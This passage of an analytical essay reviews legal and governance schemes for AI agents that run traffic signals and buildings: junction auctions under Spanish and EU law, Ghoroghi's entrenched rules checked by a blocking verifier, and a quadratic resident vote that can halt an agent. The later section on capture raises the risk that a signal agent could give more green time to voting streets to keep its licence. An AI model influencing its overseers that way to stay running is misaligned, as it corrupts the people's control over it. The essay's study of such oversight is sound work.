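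The duty to avoid undue preference would probably not bar a utility from selling priority, provided a regulator approved the terms and similar customers could all buy on them. Suppose two identical factories sit on the same grid and one pays extra to stay connected longer. That is defensible if the other factory turned down the same offer. If the utility made the offer only to a factory it owned, it would plainly be showing undue preference. Regulators would probably also resist a scheme that left poor households with an unreliable basic supply.

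Hourly price changes aren't necessarily a problem, because US regulators approve the rules that wholesale markets use to set prices, not each price. An auctioned junction could work the same way. C pays 80 cents when eight drivers are waiting and nothing when the road is empty, because the charge depends on the delay that C causes. A manager that charged C more after inferring from C's phone that C was rich would have no such justification. Cities that run signals usually aren't utilities in law, though, so this duty is only a guide to how a court might think about a junction.

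### Whether a city may auction its junctions

Santos and colleagues addressed the question for roads, in an exercise they call "legal science fiction" because nobody has built such a junction. Under Spanish law, anyone may use public property in ordinary ways, such as driving along a street, for free and without a permit. Unusually intensive or profitable use needs an authorisation, and use that shuts others out needs a concession.

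The team wants drivers to get free passage after a wait, which would keep driving an ordinary use. A free alternative route would do the same. The team also says the junction should show drivers how long the wait will be, so that they can decide whether to pay.

Santos and colleagues don't think equality requires treating every vehicle alike. Spanish authorities already make different rules for residents, heavy lorries and polluting vehicles, and the country's Supreme Court has accepted that some drivers pay tolls when others don't. But the authority needs an objective public reason for treating them differently.

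EU countries may charge drivers for using roads, but Germany planned to offset its charge with lower vehicle tax for owners of German-registered cars. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that this discriminated by nationality. A city that shared its auction revenue only among residents, or gave credits only to them, might face a similar challenge.

The state, the region and the city each own some of Madrid's roads. In Vasirani and Ossowski's design, every junction sets its price independently. Santos and colleagues argue that this conflicts with public bodies' duty to cooperate and use resources efficiently. Besides their price cap, they suggest a single manager for the whole network.

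Nobody should avoid blame by pointing to the software. The junction's operator would be responsible for letting two cars into the same space, and a car's manufacturer could be liable if the car ignored its slot. Drivers could challenge automated decisions in court, and a public agency would employ inspectors to audit the algorithms.

The analysis is weakest on fairness. The auction favours people with higher incomes because they bid more. Santos and colleagues call it neutral because it doesn't build profiles of its users, but it doesn't need to know anyone's income to have this effect. The paper's income-based discounts would do more for equality than the lack of profiling, and somebody would have to set those discounts too.

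### Rules that the agents can't change

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes a small set of higher rules to control infrastructure agents once they are in operation. The rules bind every agent, whoever built it, and are *entrenched*, meaning they are harder to change than ordinary rules. A separate verifier, which holds a running model of the physical system, checks each command before it reaches the equipment.

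Ghoroghi uses a hypothetical office building as an example. On a hot afternoon, the grid's agent asks the building to use 120 kilowatts less between two and four o'clock, and the building must answer within 60 seconds. The ordinary rules cap the temperature at 26 degrees, but the tenants' agent may agree to 27 for a payment. An entrenched rule sets an absolute ceiling of 28 to protect people who have no part in the bargaining.

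The building's agent proposes to reduce cooling. The verifier predicts that the top floor will reach 27.5 degrees, with a margin of error of 1.2. It checks entrenched rules against the worst case, which is 28.7 degrees and over the limit, so it blocks the command. The agent then proposes a gentler plan that cools the building beforehand. The prediction is now 26.7 degrees and the worst case 27.9, so the verifier accepts the plan 47 seconds after the original request.

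Ghoroghi also has a test for which rules to entrench. A rule qualifies if the worst harm to outsiders from letting the participants change it exceeds the worst harm to everyone from being stuck with it. A limit on red time passes easily because pedestrians would have no say in changing it, while the city, its supplier and the wallet companies would. Extra green for buses is a weaker candidate because a city may want to adjust it every year.

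The verifier will sometimes be wrong. Wrongly blocked commands are harder to detect than wrongly allowed ones, because thermometers will show if the building overheats, but nobody can observe what a blocked command would have done. Ghoroghi would let operators appeal to human auditors, who could rerun the blocked plan on a more accurate model. Anyone harmed by a mistake would get compensation, but Ghoroghi leaves open whether the building's owner, the verifier's operator, the agents' suppliers or a shared fund should pay.

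### A priced vote on the agent

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, would ask the people an agent affects whether it should keep running. In each period, verified residents spend a special currency either to authorise the agent or to halt it. The support on each side is

support = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

Five supporters who each spend 4 produce (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, while one objector who spends 36 produces 36. The objector spent more than the supporters' combined 20, but the agent runs because its support is broader.

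An agent can start only if its support exceeds the opposition by a set margin, and it can continue with a smaller one. Its support must also reach a minimum level, the *participation floor*. An agent that passes receives a digital licence for a limited amount of computing, below a safety ceiling that no vote can raise, and it stops when the licence runs out. Its operator posts a bond, which goes to objectors the agent has harmed if an adjudicator confirms the harm.

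Chandra and colleagues rate city and grid allocation a strong fit, partly because a smaller computing budget would restrain the agent. That restraint seems doubtful for traffic lights, which need little computing, so the licence would work more like an on/off switch. Residents also can't use the vote to set the agent's objective. A resident who wants the signal to count people instead of vehicles could only spend credits on halting it and hope that the city offers something else.

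### Capture, low turnout and slow decisions

Ghoroghi's scheme makes quiet favours harder, because changing an entrenched rule requires notice, the consent of every class of party and human approval. But these requirements also protect bad rules. If taxi firms got their priority into the original list, they could refuse to consent to its removal. It therefore matters a great deal who writes the first version, and Ghoroghi treats that as an open question.

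The square roots in the other scheme limit one rich participant but not an organised group. If the objector gave 4 credits to each of nine friends, the same 36 credits would produce (9 × 2)² = 324 and outweigh the supporters' 100. Chandra and colleagues assume that some outside system prevents such collusion. They are more worried that the agent might influence its voters. For example, a traffic-signal agent whose licence depended on residents' votes could learn to give more green time to streets whose residents vote. They have no complete defence against this.

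Low turnout does less damage to entrenched rules, since a limit on how long a light stays red protects even pedestrians who have never heard of it. Turnout does matter when the rules are being written, and Ghoroghi accepts that tenants may have agents they didn't choose speaking for them.

Turnout is a much bigger problem for a priced vote. Suppose the participation floor is 50 and only three supporters take part, spending 4 each. Their support is (3 × √4)² = 36, so the agent stops, even though nobody objected. The traffic signal would then return to simpler timing, which could leave everyone waiting longer. Lowering the floor to 30 would keep the agent running, but three people could then authorise it for the whole district. Somebody also has to decide first who belongs to the community, so commuters from the next town may not have a vote.

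Neither scheme needs to slow the second-by-second work. Ghoroghi's verifier took four seconds to reject the first plan in the example, which would be tight for a traffic signal, but checking a green against a table of limits is much faster than predicting a building's temperature. Changing the rules is slow by design, which is acceptable for a limit on red but a problem when a bus weight turns out to be wrong and needs correcting.

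Chandra and colleagues' vote happens once a period, and a halt leads to a review in which the operator can respond, so the vote would come too late to help anyone stuck at a light that morning. It suits decisions that are due anyway, such as whether to extend a pilot. Vancouver will face such a decision when its agreement with Google ends at the end of 2027, and a council could ask residents through an ordinary vote or consultation, without creating a currency for it.
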